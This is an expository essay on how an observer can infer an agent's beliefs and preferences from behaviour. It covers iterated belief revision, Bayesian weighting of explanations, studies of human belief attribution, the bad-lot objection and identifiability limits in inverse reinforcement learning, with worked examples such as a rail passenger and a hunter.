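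The record about Anna shows how much an observer can lose. In ⟨(p, s, ∅), (q, ⊤, {s}), (r, ¬q, ∅)⟩, the agent hears that her car is in the car park (p), that she is abroad (q) and that a neighbour saw her in town (r), while s means that she is at work. If the agent may have heard something else between these inputs, the safe beliefs shrink as follows:

| Moment | Strongest safe belief if the record is complete | Strongest safe belief if there may be gaps |
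|---|---|---|
| Before any input | (¬q ∨ ¬r) ∧ (p → (s ∧ ¬q)) | p → s |
| After p | s ∧ ¬q | s |
| After q | q ∧ ¬r | ⊤ |
| After r | r ∧ ¬q | ¬q |

Before the agent heard q, someone may have told it that Anna was not at work, which would explain why it stopped believing s. The record would then also fit an agent that was certain from the start that she was neither abroad nor seen in town, even though such an agent would have rejected both q and r. The observer can still conclude that the agent held the two beliefs noted directly. It can also conclude that the agent initially believed p → s, because there is no gap between the agent's initial state and its response to p.

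Conclusions about the core also hold despite gaps in the record if they rest on a single input and the agent's response to it. If an agent hears p and immediately afterwards believes ¬p, its core entails ¬p, whatever the observer missed earlier or later.

### How many missed inputs to assume

An observer who suspects gaps in the record must decide how many missed inputs to allow for. Nittka and Booth prove that allowing for one more can only weaken the core or leave it unchanged. The extra input could be a tautology, which doesn't change the agent's beliefs, so every explanation that worked without it still works.

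The observer should therefore assume the maximum number that could have occurred. Assuming too many only loses some predictions the observer could have made, whereas assuming too few may make the computed core too strong, and the observer will then predict that the agent rejects something it would accept.

Even if there is no maximum, the observer needs to add only a limited number of entries:

- If the agent could have heard any number of inputs at any time, one missed input between each two neighbouring recorded ones is enough. It can combine everything relevant that the agent heard in that gap. Inputs before the first recorded one belong to the initial state, and inputs after the last one come too late to affect the record.
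- If gaps are possible only in certain places, each needs at most as many missed inputs as there are recorded inputs after it. For a record with five inputs and gaps after the second and the fourth, this means three in the first gap and one in the second.
- If the observer knows the maximum number and it is too small to fill every gap, the observer has to try all the placements. The agent's core entails the disjunction of the weakest cores from all of them, although that disjunction may not itself be an acceptable core. A conclusion about the agent's beliefs is safe only if it is safe for every placement. With ten recorded inputs and three missed ones, there are 286.

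### If the agent is insincere or revises differently

Even when the record is complete, a safe conclusion can be relied on only if the agent is sincere and revises by f. Suppose the passenger, hoping for a refund, says she will miss her connection. Then the observer can't even conclude that she believed p → q. An observer who doubts a reply can replace it with ⊤ in the record and keep the conclusions that are still safe. For the passenger's one-entry record, the only one left is that she had a view on whether the 9:40 was running.

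A wrong assumption about the revision method is harder to allow for. Nittka and Booth describe f as a version of lexicographic revision in which the agent can reject inputs. *On Mixed Iterated Revisions* (Liberatore, 2021) gives an example where a different method seems more sensible. A friend tells a hunter that there is a strange bird in a thicket (b), and a postman adds that he saw something red there (r). The hunter throws stones into the thicket and nothing moves. He concludes that there is no bird (¬b) and that the two men had tricked him, so he stops believing r as well.

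Natural revision gives this result because, when the hunter hears r, it moves up only the most plausible worlds where r is true. Since b is true in all of those worlds, the hunter believes r only as long as he believes b. Under f, an agent with no core beliefs would have kept r, because r is consistent with ¬b.

Suppose an observer who assumes f records the hunter's responses as

⟨(b, b, ∅), (r, r, ∅), (¬b, ¬b, {r})⟩.

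The observer can explain the loss of r only by assuming a core that entails r → b. Two conclusions then pass the test for safety. The first is that the hunter now believes there is nothing red in the thicket, and the second is that he would reject the claim that there is a red animal there which isn't a bird. Both are false, because he has no view on r and no core belief about it. If the observer had asked him and recorded ¬r as a non-belief too, no explanation would have fitted the record, and the observer would have noticed the problem.

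### How people revise their beliefs

Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, report three user studies that compare how people revise their beliefs with the classical principle that an agent should change its beliefs no more than it has to. They gave participants a general rule and a fact about a particular case, then information that contradicted what the two implied. One rule was that worried people find it difficult to concentrate. The harder problems had two rules, and in the hardest the new information conflicted with the consequences of both.

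In the first study, participants had to explain the contradiction. In the second, participants received explanations from the first study, which the researchers said came from a trustworthy source, and decided which statements to keep, discard or alter. The third study repeated this with each rule split into four specific instances.

| Study | Participants | What counted as non-minimal | Non-minimal responses |
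|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | The explanation implied changing or discarding a rule | 416 of 499 (83.4%) |
| 2 | 60 | Changing or discarding a rule, or more than two statements | 413 of 483 (85.5%) |
| 3 | 60 | More changes than consistency required | 317 of 472 (67.2%) |

These totals leave out the 11 to 13 per cent of responses that the researchers could not classify. In the third study, participants averaged 2.14 and 2.87 changes in the two easier types of problem, where one was enough. In the hardest type they averaged 3.81, where at most two were needed.

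The first two studies don't show that people depart from classical theory. Vasileiou and colleagues call changing a rule non-minimal because a rule contains more information than a single fact, and they note that this is not the classical notion of minimality. Classical methods allow an agent to give up either the rule or the fact. An agent that uses f and has no core beliefs gives up whichever it heard first.

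The third study is closer to a real conflict, because f skips a formula only if it contradicts what the agent has already collected. In the easier problems, an agent that stored each instance as a separate formula would have given up only one. But the participants had also received an explanation, for example that people with good coping strategies can concentrate despite being worried. Such an explanation casts doubt on every instance of the rule, so changing several may have been reasonable.

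The first study suggests a more practical difficulty. The participants easily came up with reasons for the contradictions, whereas an agent that uses f adds only what it hears to its sequence. An explanation that a person thinks of may act like an input that the observer could not record. The observer can treat it as a missed input, but can then safely draw fewer conclusions.

The studies provide little evidence about core beliefs, because the researchers intended participants to accept the contradictory information. They also didn't follow any participants through a longer series of inputs, where lexicographic and natural revision differ.

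### Agents that mix methods

Liberatore's hunter doesn't use natural revision for everything. A policeman tells him that the law forbids hunting red animals. This is a general rule, so the hunter should use lexicographic revision, which applies it to every possible case and not only to the situation he thinks he is in. Booth, in work with Thomas Meyer that Liberatore quotes, agrees that in most cases an agent "ought not to stick to the same revision operator".

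If the observer doesn't know which method the agent used for each input, the number of possible explanations grows quickly. Liberatore defines eight kinds of revision for rankings of worlds without core beliefs. With two variables and three inputs, each of which may be handled by any of the eight methods, there are 75 · 8³ = 38,400 combinations of initial ranking and methods. For ten inputs, there are more than a billion sequences of methods alone. Many combinations lead to the same beliefs. An observer who knows how the agent got a piece of information may be able to rule some combinations out.

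An agent that mixes revision methods can also reach states that it couldn't reach with one of them alone. *Iterated belief revision* (Liberatore, 2025) compares methods by the states they can reach. Lexicographic revision can reverse an agent's entire ranking, but it can't make two worlds equally plausible once they differ. Full meet revision puts the best worlds where the input is true at the top and all the other worlds together on one level below, so it can make differing worlds equal but can't reverse every ranking.

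Wrong assumptions about how an agent revises its beliefs affect hypothetical reasoning, in which a conclusion is safe if its denial leaves no explanation. Under f, an agent that has heard p will always believe either p or ¬p afterwards, however many inputs the observer missed. But suppose an agent with no initial opinions uses full meet revision and hears p, then p ∧ q, then ¬(p ∧ q). The second input puts the world where p ∧ q holds at the top and the other three together on the level below. The third input moves those three to the top, so the agent no longer has a view on p. The more revision methods the observer allows for, the more often a conclusion's denial will have an explanation. Nittka and Booth leave open whether an observer can find out which method an agent uses.

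Some conclusions hold under all eight methods. For a given ranking, the methods agree on what the agent believes immediately after an input and differ only in the new ranking they produce. If the input is consistent with the agent's beliefs, the agent adds it and keeps everything else. This is enough to show that the passenger initially believed p → q and, if the record about Anna is complete, that the agent believed ¬q just before it heard q.

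But the core belief ¬q ∨ ¬r in that record depends on f. An agent with no core beliefs that uses natural revision can produce the same record if it initially ranks the worlds where p ∧ s ∧ ¬q is true highest and those where q ∧ ¬r is true next. This agent would accept the message that Anna is abroad and the neighbour saw her in town, although an observer who assumed f would have thought it safe to predict that the agent would reject it.

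## Giving probabilities to explanations instead of choosing one

An observer who has to act before finding a safe conclusion can keep all the explanations and give each one a probability. The probability of a conclusion is then the sum of the probabilities of the explanations that support it. The observer can't work out these probabilities from the record alone.

### Why the record leaves the odds alone

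Before looking at the agent's responses, the observer gives each state E a prior probability, P(E). Let P(o | E) be the probability of the recorded responses if the agent started in E and received the recorded inputs. Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability, which the observer should hold after seeing the record:

P(E | o) = P(E) · P(o | E) / P(o)

To compare two explanations, E₁ and E₂, we divide one posterior by the other. P(o) cancels, which leaves

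P(E₁ | o) / P(E₂ | o) = [P(E₁) / P(E₂)] · [P(o | E₁) / P(o | E₂)].

If both explanations predict the record equally well, the last fraction is 1, so the record doesn't change their odds. An observer who thought E₁ ten times as likely as E₂ before seeing the record must still think so afterwards. A longer record doesn't change the odds either if both explanations predict all of it equally well.

Under the revision rule f, a state fixes the agent's beliefs after every input. So any two explanations of a record predict it equally well, provided the observer would have noted the same things whichever was true. Updating on the record then only removes the states that don't fit it and divides their probability among the rest in proportion to their prior probabilities. A safe conclusion therefore gets probability 1 whatever the prior. If the explanations disagree about a conclusion, a suitable prior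 can give it any probability between 0 and 1.

### The passenger's 64 states

The passenger hears that the 9:40 is not running (p) and believes that she will miss her connection (q). Two variables give 149 possible states. Of these, 64 explain her record, and she accepts p in 62 of them. If every state has the same prior probability, the probability that she accepts p is 62/64, or about 97%.

An observer could also be neutral in another way, by giving each of the 15 possible cores the same probability and dividing it equally among the rankings that go with that core. Each core then counts in proportion to the share of its rankings that explain the record. For the eight acceptable cores that allow p, these shares add up to

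1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1/3 + 5/13 + 5/13 + 31/75 ≈ 5.52.

They add up to 1 + 1/3 ≈ 1.33 for the two acceptable cores that exclude p, so the probability that she accepted p is 5.52/(5.52 + 1.33), or about 81%. We calculated these figures, and the others in the table, from the earlier count of states.

| Conclusion, given the record | Equal weight on states | Equal weight on cores |
|---|---|---|
| She accepted p | 96.9% | 80.5% |
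| She already believed q before the message | 68.8% | 79.3% |
| If the program now tells her ¬p, she will believe q | 46.9% | 67.3% |
| If the program now tells her ¬p, she will believe ¬q | 40.6% | 28.4% |
| If the program now tells her ¬p, she will have no view on q | 12.5% | 4.3% |

Her reply barely changes the probabilities in the first row. Before she replied, the probability that she would accept p was already 96.6% with equal weight on states and 80% with equal weight on cores. The reply adds little because it is about as common in states where she would accept p as in states where she would reject it. With equal weight on states, she believes q after the message in 62 of the 144 states where she would accept p (43%) and in 2 of the 5 where she would reject it (40%).

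The gap between 97% and 81% therefore comes from the priors. The core ⊤ allows all four worlds and so has 75 rankings, which gives it about half the prior weight if we count states but only one fifteenth if we count cores. Neither prior is based on knowledge of railway passengers.

The rational explanation, the exact state [(p → q), ⊤], has a probability of only 1.6% with equal weight on states and 0.2% with equal weight on cores. It also implies that, before the message, she did not firmly expect to miss her connection, and both priors give that a probability below one half. Booth and Nittka chose this state because it ascribes so little belief to her, but equal weights give more probability to agents with opinions, because there are more ways of having opinions than of having none.

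Some decisions are the same under either prior. Suppose the program's penalty is 1 for offering a later train needlessly and 10 for failing to offer one to a passenger who needs it. The program should then make the offer if the probability that she needs it is above 1/11, or about 9%. If she needs it whenever she accepted p, the program should make the offer under either prior. But an observer who required 90% certainty before acting would act under one prior and not the other.

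A better prior could come from experience. If the program had told thousands of passengers about cancelled trains and one in fifty had insisted that the train was running, it could start from that figure. It could also use evidence about how people talk, since someone who rejects the message will often say so, and the passenger didn't. Suppose a passenger who rejects p but believes q is only a quarter as likely to mention only q as one who accepts p. The two kinds of explanation then no longer predict the record equally well, and with equal weight on cores, the probability that she accepted p rises from 81% to 94%. To use this evidence, the observer needs a theory of how beliefs lead to behaviour.

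### Inferring beliefs and desires together

Cognitive scientists have developed such theories to model how people understand one another. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives the example of Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may want a book and believe that the library is open, or he may be almost certain that it is closed but need the book badly enough to try anyway. A stronger desire can make up for a weaker belief, so his walk fits both explanations. If he arrives after hours with a book due the next day, a third explanation becomes plausible: he knows that the library is closed and wants to use the night drop box.

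Their model treats the agent as solving a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way of describing choices by someone who sees only part of the situation. It works as follows:

1. The agent starts with a degree of belief in each possible arrangement of its surroundings and a strength of desire for each goal.
2. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule as new things come into view.
3. It tends to choose the action with the best balance of expected reward and cost. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value given the agent's beliefs and desires, and β sets how consistently the agent picks the best one.
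4. The observer calculates how probable the agent's path is under each combination of initial beliefs and desires, and multiplies this by the combination's prior probability.

For example, if β is 1, an action whose value is 2 units lower than another's is about 0.14 times as likely to be chosen. A path can therefore be possible under two explanations but more likely under one of them, so observing it can change their odds.

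Baker and colleagues tested the model with animations of a hungry student looking for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but it has only two parking spots, and a building can hide one of them. In one animation the student passes the Korean truck, looks behind the building, finds the Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. He would have stopped at the Korean truck the first time if he had liked Korean food best, and stayed at the Lebanese truck if he had liked Lebanese food best. The model infers that he wanted the Mexican truck most, although it never appears, and that he thought it might be behind the building.

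Sixteen participants rated, on seven-point scales, how much the student liked each truck and what he had initially believed about the hidden spot. The analysis covered 54 of the 78 trials. Baker and colleagues left out the trials that stopped partway, because many participants had found them confusing. They compared the average ratings with the full model and with two simpler versions of it:

| Model | Correlation with judgements of desires | Correlation with judgements of beliefs |
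|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| The student knows where every truck is | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| The student never updates his initial beliefs | 0.61 | 0.39 |

The simpler versions do worse even on desires, so people seem to consider what the student could see and what he learned on the way. Baker and colleagues suggest that beliefs are harder to infer because actions rarely point to them directly. Reaching for a glass shows that someone wants a drink, but no movement shows her beliefs about its contents as directly.

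These correlations measure agreement between the model and people. They can't show that either correctly identifies an agent's beliefs and desires, because the animated student had none. The model also depends on its assumptions about how agents act. In five trials the student took a detour that made no sense for any combination of beliefs and desires in the model, and these trials accounted for most of the largest mismatches with human judgements.

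### Which beliefs people mention

An observer who has given a probability to every possible belief still has to decide which ones to mention. In *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025) studied this choice with a puzzle game in which a player searches boxes for keys to unlock doors and reach a treasure chest. They made six maps, each in three versions. Forty-one participants watched the player's moves and ranked three statements about the player's beliefs by how likely they would be to give each as a description.

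The researchers then scored the statements in three ways. Accuracy was the probability that the statement was true, given the player's moves. Informativity was how much a listener would learn from it if they could see the game but had drawn no conclusions from the moves. Causal relevance reflected both whether the player would have acted differently without the belief and whether the belief would have led to the observed actions. If a player walks to box 1, the belief that it contains a blue key is causally relevant. The belief that box 2 is empty may be certain, but it explains the walk less well.

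| Factors in the model | Correlation with participants' rankings |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.36 |
| Informativity | 0.43 |
| Accuracy and informativity | 0.68 |
| Causal relevance | 0.81 |
| All three | 0.82 |

This result doesn't show that people hardly care whether a belief attribution is true. Ying and colleagues expected people to prefer true statements to false ones, so they deliberately chose statements that were all plausible, which gave accuracy less chance to make a difference. Participants also ranked what felt natural to say, which may differ from what they would bet on. Still, the result is a reason for caution when an observer explains someone's behaviour by a single belief. That belief may have come to mind because it would account for the action well, and other beliefs may be at least as probable.

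Ying and colleagues also faced the effect that separates 97% from 81%. Their model starts with equal weights on the player's possible belief states, so a statement that is true in more of those states starts with a higher probability. Earlier work had found that this effect made the model fit human responses less well, so they gave each statement a 50–50 prior when calculating accuracy. If we do the same for the statement that the passenger accepts p, and weight the states equally within each group, her reply raises its probability from 50% to only 52%.

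### What explaining does to confidence

People who settle on one explanation tend to become more confident in it, even if they learn nothing new. In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, Koehler (1991) reviewed experiments in which people expressed more confidence that a possibility was true after explaining or imagining it. He argued that people do this task by temporarily assuming the possibility is true and asking how well it accounts for the evidence, which changes what information they look for and how they judge the evidence, at the expense of other possibilities. On this view, any task that requires people to treat a hypothesis as true is enough to raise their confidence in it. Tešić and Hahn later described the effect of explanation on confidence as a consistent finding.

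An observer who works out an agent's beliefs from the rational explanation is doing this kind of task. Under Bayes' rule, working through an explanation is not evidence for it. The observer might reasonably become more confident if the work revealed a connection they had missed, but the experiments suggest that such discoveries don't fully explain why people become more confident.

*Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) reports three experiments on whether explaining a second possibility removes the effect. In the first, 307 students read about a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter. Each had given two risky and two cautious answers on a test, so the material showed no link between taking risks and success. Some students then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, and others explained why they might make worse ones. All of them rated the real relationship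 from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), where 7 meant no relationship.

Students who had explained nothing gave an average rating of 8.24, compared with 10.12 for those who had explained a positive relationship and 5.87 for those who had explained a negative one. The last two groups had drawn opposite conclusions from the same evidence, so at least one of them was wrong. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in their confidence in their ratings. Students who had explained two different relationships gave average ratings between 8.24 and 8.93, about the same as students who had explained none.

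In the second experiment, 548 students read about two fictional school football teams and explained a narrow or a convincing win by one of them. A second explanation again removed the bias, even when both explanations were of a win by the same team. Students who explained two wins by the same team still remembered a larger share of facts favouring that team than students who had explained nothing, so their better judgements can't have come from a more balanced memory. Hirt and Markman think a second explanation makes people realise the outcome is less predictable than it seemed, and that they then consider further possibilities on their own.

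The third experiment tested this with 115 baseball fans during the 1993 season. The fans read about the seven teams in one division, and most then explained how the Montreal Expos might finish first. Some also explained how another team might do so. The alternatives included the Florida Marlins, a new team that fans in the comparison group ranked last on average.

| What the fans explained | Average probability given to an Expos win |
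|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| The Expos | 69% |
| The Expos, then the St. Louis Cardinals | 45% |
| The Expos, then the Chicago Cubs | 51% |
| The Expos, then a team of their own choice | 45% |
| The Expos, then the Florida Marlins | 64% |

A plausible alternative brought the estimates back down, while an implausible one had almost no effect. Fans who had explained a win by the Cardinals or the Cubs didn't rank that team higher than the comparison group did. But they ranked the Philadelphia Phillies higher than fans who had explained only an Expos win did, although neither group had been asked to explain a Phillies win. The Phillies were leading the division at the time, so the second explanation seems to have made these fans think of other contenders.

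Hirt and Markman call the lower estimates debiased, but this only means that they matched the estimates of people who had explained nothing, not that they were accurate. The Phillies won the division, though even the comparison group had given the Expos an average chance of 46%. The experiments concerned sports results and a general relationship, so we can only suppose that explanations of another person's beliefs work in the same way. If they do, an observer of the passenger would gain little from considering someone with an unshakeable opinion on every subject, and more from considering a passenger who doubts the program because she can see the 9:40 at the platform.

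### The best of a bad lot

Considering alternatives helps only if the observer thinks of the right ones. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen raised this problem in 1989 as an objection to inference to the best explanation, which *Reactionary responses to the Bad Lot Objection* describes as inferring a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than any available competitor. He argued that the available hypotheses may all be false, in which case the best one is only the best of a bad lot. To believe that the best hypothesis is probably true, we must already have reason to think that the truth is among the candidates.

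*A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven, van Fraassen and colleagues, 1997) points out that even if the best possible explanation were always true, we can choose only from the explanations we have thought of. We would also need to know that none of the ones we missed is as good as the best one we have. *Van Fraassen's Best of a Bad Lot Objection* (2021) states the objection with a bolder premise, that the truth is always more likely to lie among the hypotheses nobody has formulated. That premise would need its own argument, but van Fraassen's challenge is already serious if we merely have no reason to think the truth is more likely to lie among the hypotheses we have formulated.

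One response is to claim only that the best explanation is more probable than its rivals, not that it is probable. Elliott (2021), in *Inference to the best explanation and the new size elitism*, finds this weaker claim in the work of Peter Lipton, a leading defender of inference to the best explanation. Bayes' rule partly supports it, because the odds between two explanations don't depend on any third explanation, including one that nobody has thought of. But if the two predict the record equally well, the odds between them depend only on the prior. Relative odds are also of little use to the travel program if it can't estimate how likely it is that the passenger needs a train.

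Lipton and Stathis Psillos also replied that scientists' background knowledge has already narrowed the set of hypotheses they choose from, and that because this knowledge is at least approximately true, the remaining hypotheses are worth choosing from. An observer of the passenger who has met many travellers can say something similar. But the observer then also needs a reason to trust that background knowledge.

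Schupbach (2014), in *Is the Bad Lot Objection Just Misguided?*, rejects the objection altogether. He argues that if it were a serious problem for inference to the best explanation, it would be a serious problem for every form of inference, and that it criticizes inference to the best explanation for not doing something it was never meant to do. A valid deduction from false premises can also lead to a false conclusion, and we don't consider that a flaw in the rules of logic. *There are No Bad Lots* (2024) goes further and argues that a version of inference to the best explanation is deductively valid, so its conclusion must be true if its premises are.

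These replies may show that the form of inference is not at fault, but an observer who wants to rely on the conclusion still has to check whether the premises are true. In the passenger's case, the list of 149 states is complete only if she revises her beliefs by f and two variables are enough to describe them.

The observer can allow for an incomplete list by reserving some probability for agents of an unknown kind. Suppose we reserve 10% and divide the other 90% equally among the 149 states. The listed states together give the passenger's reply a probability of 64/149, or 43%, but we don't know how likely an unknown kind of agent would be to give it. If such an agent could never have given it, the reserved share falls to zero. If such an agent was certain to, the share rises to

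0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 · 64/149) ≈ 21%.

We don't know whether such an agent would accept p either. The probability that the passenger accepted the message was 97% when we considered only the listed states, but it could now be anywhere from 77% to 98%.

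## The same problem when choices are explained by preferences

So far the observer has worked from what the agent believed after each input, but often an observer sees only what the agent does. Suppose the passenger hears that the 9:40 is not running, says nothing, and gets on a bus. To explain this, the observer has to ascribe to her beliefs, desires, and some degree of skill in acting on them. Baker and colleagues' model inferred a hungry student's beliefs and desires together, but it assumed a fixed way of choosing and needed prior probabilities to decide between explanations that fit equally well. Without such assumptions, an observer can conclude even less from an agent's choices than from its replies.

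### A perfectly rational agent

In the easiest case for the observer, the passenger is perfectly rational and knows where each action leads, and the observer knows all this. Only her desires are unknown. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, studies how to infer them.

In its standard model, actions take the agent from one state to another, and a reward function R gives each step a number for how much the agent likes it. A policy assigns an action to each state. The agent multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total discounted reward.

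In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal, and found that there are usually a great many. One of them is zero everywhere, which would mean that the passenger doesn't care about anything and the bus is as good a choice as any other. Every policy is optimal for that reward, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes, so it is always a possible solution.

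Desires differ from beliefs here, because an agent without desires can produce any behaviour, whereas the passenger's reply required some opinions. The zero reward is also useless for predicting what she will do tomorrow, since it allows any action.

Other rewards explain her choice and can be used to predict what she will do. Suppose γ is 0.9 and she can get home by bus or by a later train. She dislikes paying the bus fare (−2) but likes arriving early (10). Waiting on the platform has a reward of 0, and arriving late has a reward of 7. The bus gives her −2 + 0.9·10 = 7 in total and the train 0 + 0.9·7 = 6.3, so she takes the bus.

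We can now choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from a state s to a state s′. In this example, Φ is 4 at the station, −10 on the bus, 10 on the platform and 0 at home.

| Step | Original reward | Added amount | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station to bus | −2 | 0.9·(−10) − 4 = −13 | −15 |
| Bus to home | 10 | 0 + 10 = 10 | 20 |
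| Station to platform | 0 | 0.9·10 − 4 = 5 | 5 |
| Platform to home | 7 | 0 − 10 = −10 | −3 |

According to the new reward, she hates getting on buses, enjoys going to the platform and dislikes coming home by train. But the bus now gives her a total of −15 + 0.9·20 = 3, and the train gives her 5 − 0.9·3 = 2.3. Both totals have fallen by 4, so the bus's is still higher by 0.7.

This works for every Φ. On a route through the states s₀, s₁ and s₂, the additions come to

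(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀).

The middle term cancels, as would every middle term on a longer route. If Φ is zero where the route ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is the same for every route from s₀. If the route never ends, discounting shrinks the last term to zero, provided Φ is bounded.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that such additions never change which policy is best. They wanted to help machines learn faster by giving them extra rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping, without teaching them the wrong behaviour. They also proved that the only other change that is harmless in every environment is multiplying all rewards by a positive number. In a particular environment, more changes can be harmless. For example, we could raise the passenger's reward for an early arrival from 10 to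 50, and she would still take the bus.

Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives most clearly. If rewards are restricted only to lie between −10 and 10, the passenger gets 10 for each step of the bus journey and −10 for each step of the train journey. This heuristic ascribes the strongest preference the scale allows, whereas Booth and Nittka's rational explanation ascribes as little to the agent as possible. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relays an objection from 2010 that we shouldn't expect the observed behaviour to beat every alternative by a fixed margin, because real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal, and the observer's description always misses something the agent cared about.

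### What noisy choices reveal

The observer learns more from an agent that sometimes makes the worse choice. Suppose the passenger chooses as in Baker and colleagues' model, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q), where Q is an action's total value to her. The bus's value is 0.7 higher than the train's, so she takes the bus e^0.7 ≈ 2 times as often, or on about two days in three. An observer who watches her for long enough can work out the difference of 0.7 from these frequencies.

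The zero reward no longer explains her behaviour, because it implies that she takes the train on half the days. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2021 conference paper, makes this point to counter the common impression that rewards can never be identified.

The shaped reward still fits the choice frequencies, because it also puts the bus ahead by 0.7. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that the frequencies depend only on differences between the options in each state, so raising or lowering all the options in a state equally doesn't change them. Conversely, any two rewards that produce the same noisy behaviour differ only by shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives this as a theorem and stresses that more data from the same environment doesn't help distinguish such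 rewards.

This still leaves many possible rewards. One of them is the logarithm of the probability of each action. For the passenger, this is ln 0.67 ≈ −0.4 for getting on the bus, ln 0.33 ≈ −1.1 for going to the platform, and 0 for the rest of either journey, where she has no choice to make. Under this reward, she doesn't care about getting home. She only dislikes going to the platform more than getting on the bus, and she still takes the bus on two days in three.

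The difference matters when her surroundings change. Suppose she learns that today's bus will break down and never get her home, an outcome worth 0 to her. Under the original reward, the bus is now worth −2 and the train 6.3, so she would take the bus about one time in 4,000. Under the logarithmic reward, she would still take it two times in three. An observer who only wants to copy her behaviour at this station can use either reward, but one who wants to help her get home needs to know which reward is hers. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) similarly say that the inferred preferences need not be the agent's own if the aim is to imitate it, but must be as close to them as possible if the aim is to understand its motives.

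An observer can narrow the set by assuming that the reward depends only on the state. According to the *Lecture Note*, the data then determine the reward up to a constant if and only if Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)] depends on the action for every non-constant Φ, where E is the expected value. The passenger's world doesn't meet this condition because both routes take her home in two steps, so an observer can't learn from her choices how much she values being there.

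More reward functions fit the same behaviour if the reward can depend on how an action turns out. If the train is equally likely to be quick or slow, an agent who gets 7 either way behaves the same as one who gets 14 for a quick journey and nothing for a slow one, because only the average reward affects their choices. Skalse and Abate allow for such rewards, which most earlier work left out, and characterise what behaviour leaves undetermined about the reward for perfectly rational agents and two kinds of noisy ones.

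Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that observing a noisy agent under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine its reward up to a constant. But all these results assume that the observer knows how the agent's choices depend on its reward, and in practice the observer has to guess even the amount of noise. If the passenger chooses with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ), then doubling every reward and halving β leaves those probabilities unchanged. The observer therefore can't tell from her choices whether she has a mild preference that she follows fairly consistently or a strong one that she follows badly.

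People also depart from rationality in regular ways, such as discounting the future differently from the model and being sensitive to risk. Skalse and Abate say that no realistic model of human choice will ever be free of such errors, and ask how much damage they do. They cite an empirical study by Chan and colleagues (2021), which found that a wrong model of choice can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, though the errors shrank as the model improved. The inference can also go wrong if we are mistaken about what the agent can do. If the passenger didn't know there was a bus, we can't tell from her waiting for the train which she would rather take.

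### An agent of unknown rationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the observer knows how the agent chooses. They define a planner p as a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, habits and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. To set other difficulties aside, they assume that the observer knows π perfectly and so has nothing left to learn by watching.

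Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one step, which is to choose the planner that returns that policy whatever reward it receives. So even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward.

Three kinds of planner show how far apart the compatible pairs can be. Let R_π be the reward that gives 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for doing anything else. Each of these pairs explains why the passenger takes the bus:

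| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about the passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns π for any reward | 0 everywhere | She takes the bus and wants nothing |
| Rational: chooses the highest reward | R_π | She wants to do exactly what she does |
| Anti-rational: chooses the lowest reward | −R_π | She wants to do anything else, and always fails |

In the second row, Armstrong and Mindermann use a greedy planner, which looks only at the next reward. A planner with perfect foresight would do just as well, since R_π never gives more than 1 per step. The anti-rational planner in the third row reverses the greedy one.

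This would matter for a program meant to act on the passenger's behalf. Its regret is the difference between the best total reward she could have had and the total it got for her. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues (2017) that, if her reward could be anything, then whatever the program does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible for some reward. A single choice between two options shows where the half comes from. If rewards range from −1 to 1, a program that simply picks an option risks getting −1 for her when she could have had 1, a regret of 2. If it tosses a coin, it gets 0 on average in that case, a regret of 1, and no other strategy can guarantee a lower regret.

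Watching the passenger in other environments doesn't help either, because a planner can be strange in all of them. Beliefs would have posed the same problem if the observer hadn't known the revision rule. For any record and any initial state, we could invent a rule that produces the record from that state, so almost no conclusion would pass the test for safe conclusions. Fixing the rule f limited the possible explanations, as knowing the planner would here.

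### Does simplicity pick out the reasonable pair?

A scientist who faces too many hypotheses usually favours the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in two stages that favouring simplicity doesn't lead to the pair we would consider reasonable. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object.

The first stage is close to a proof. A program that produces the simplest compatible pair can produce π with one more instruction, which applies the planner to the reward. A few more instructions can then build any of the three pairs in the table from π, so each is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair. How much more complex depends on the programming language. One could design a contrived language that makes the reasonable pair short and everything else long, but Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by assumption.

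Any planner p has an opposite, −p, which treats R as p would treat −R. So −p produces the same policy from −R as p does from R. If (p, R) is the reasonable account of the passenger, then (−p, −R) fits her behaviour equally well and is about as simple, but it reverses all her preferences.

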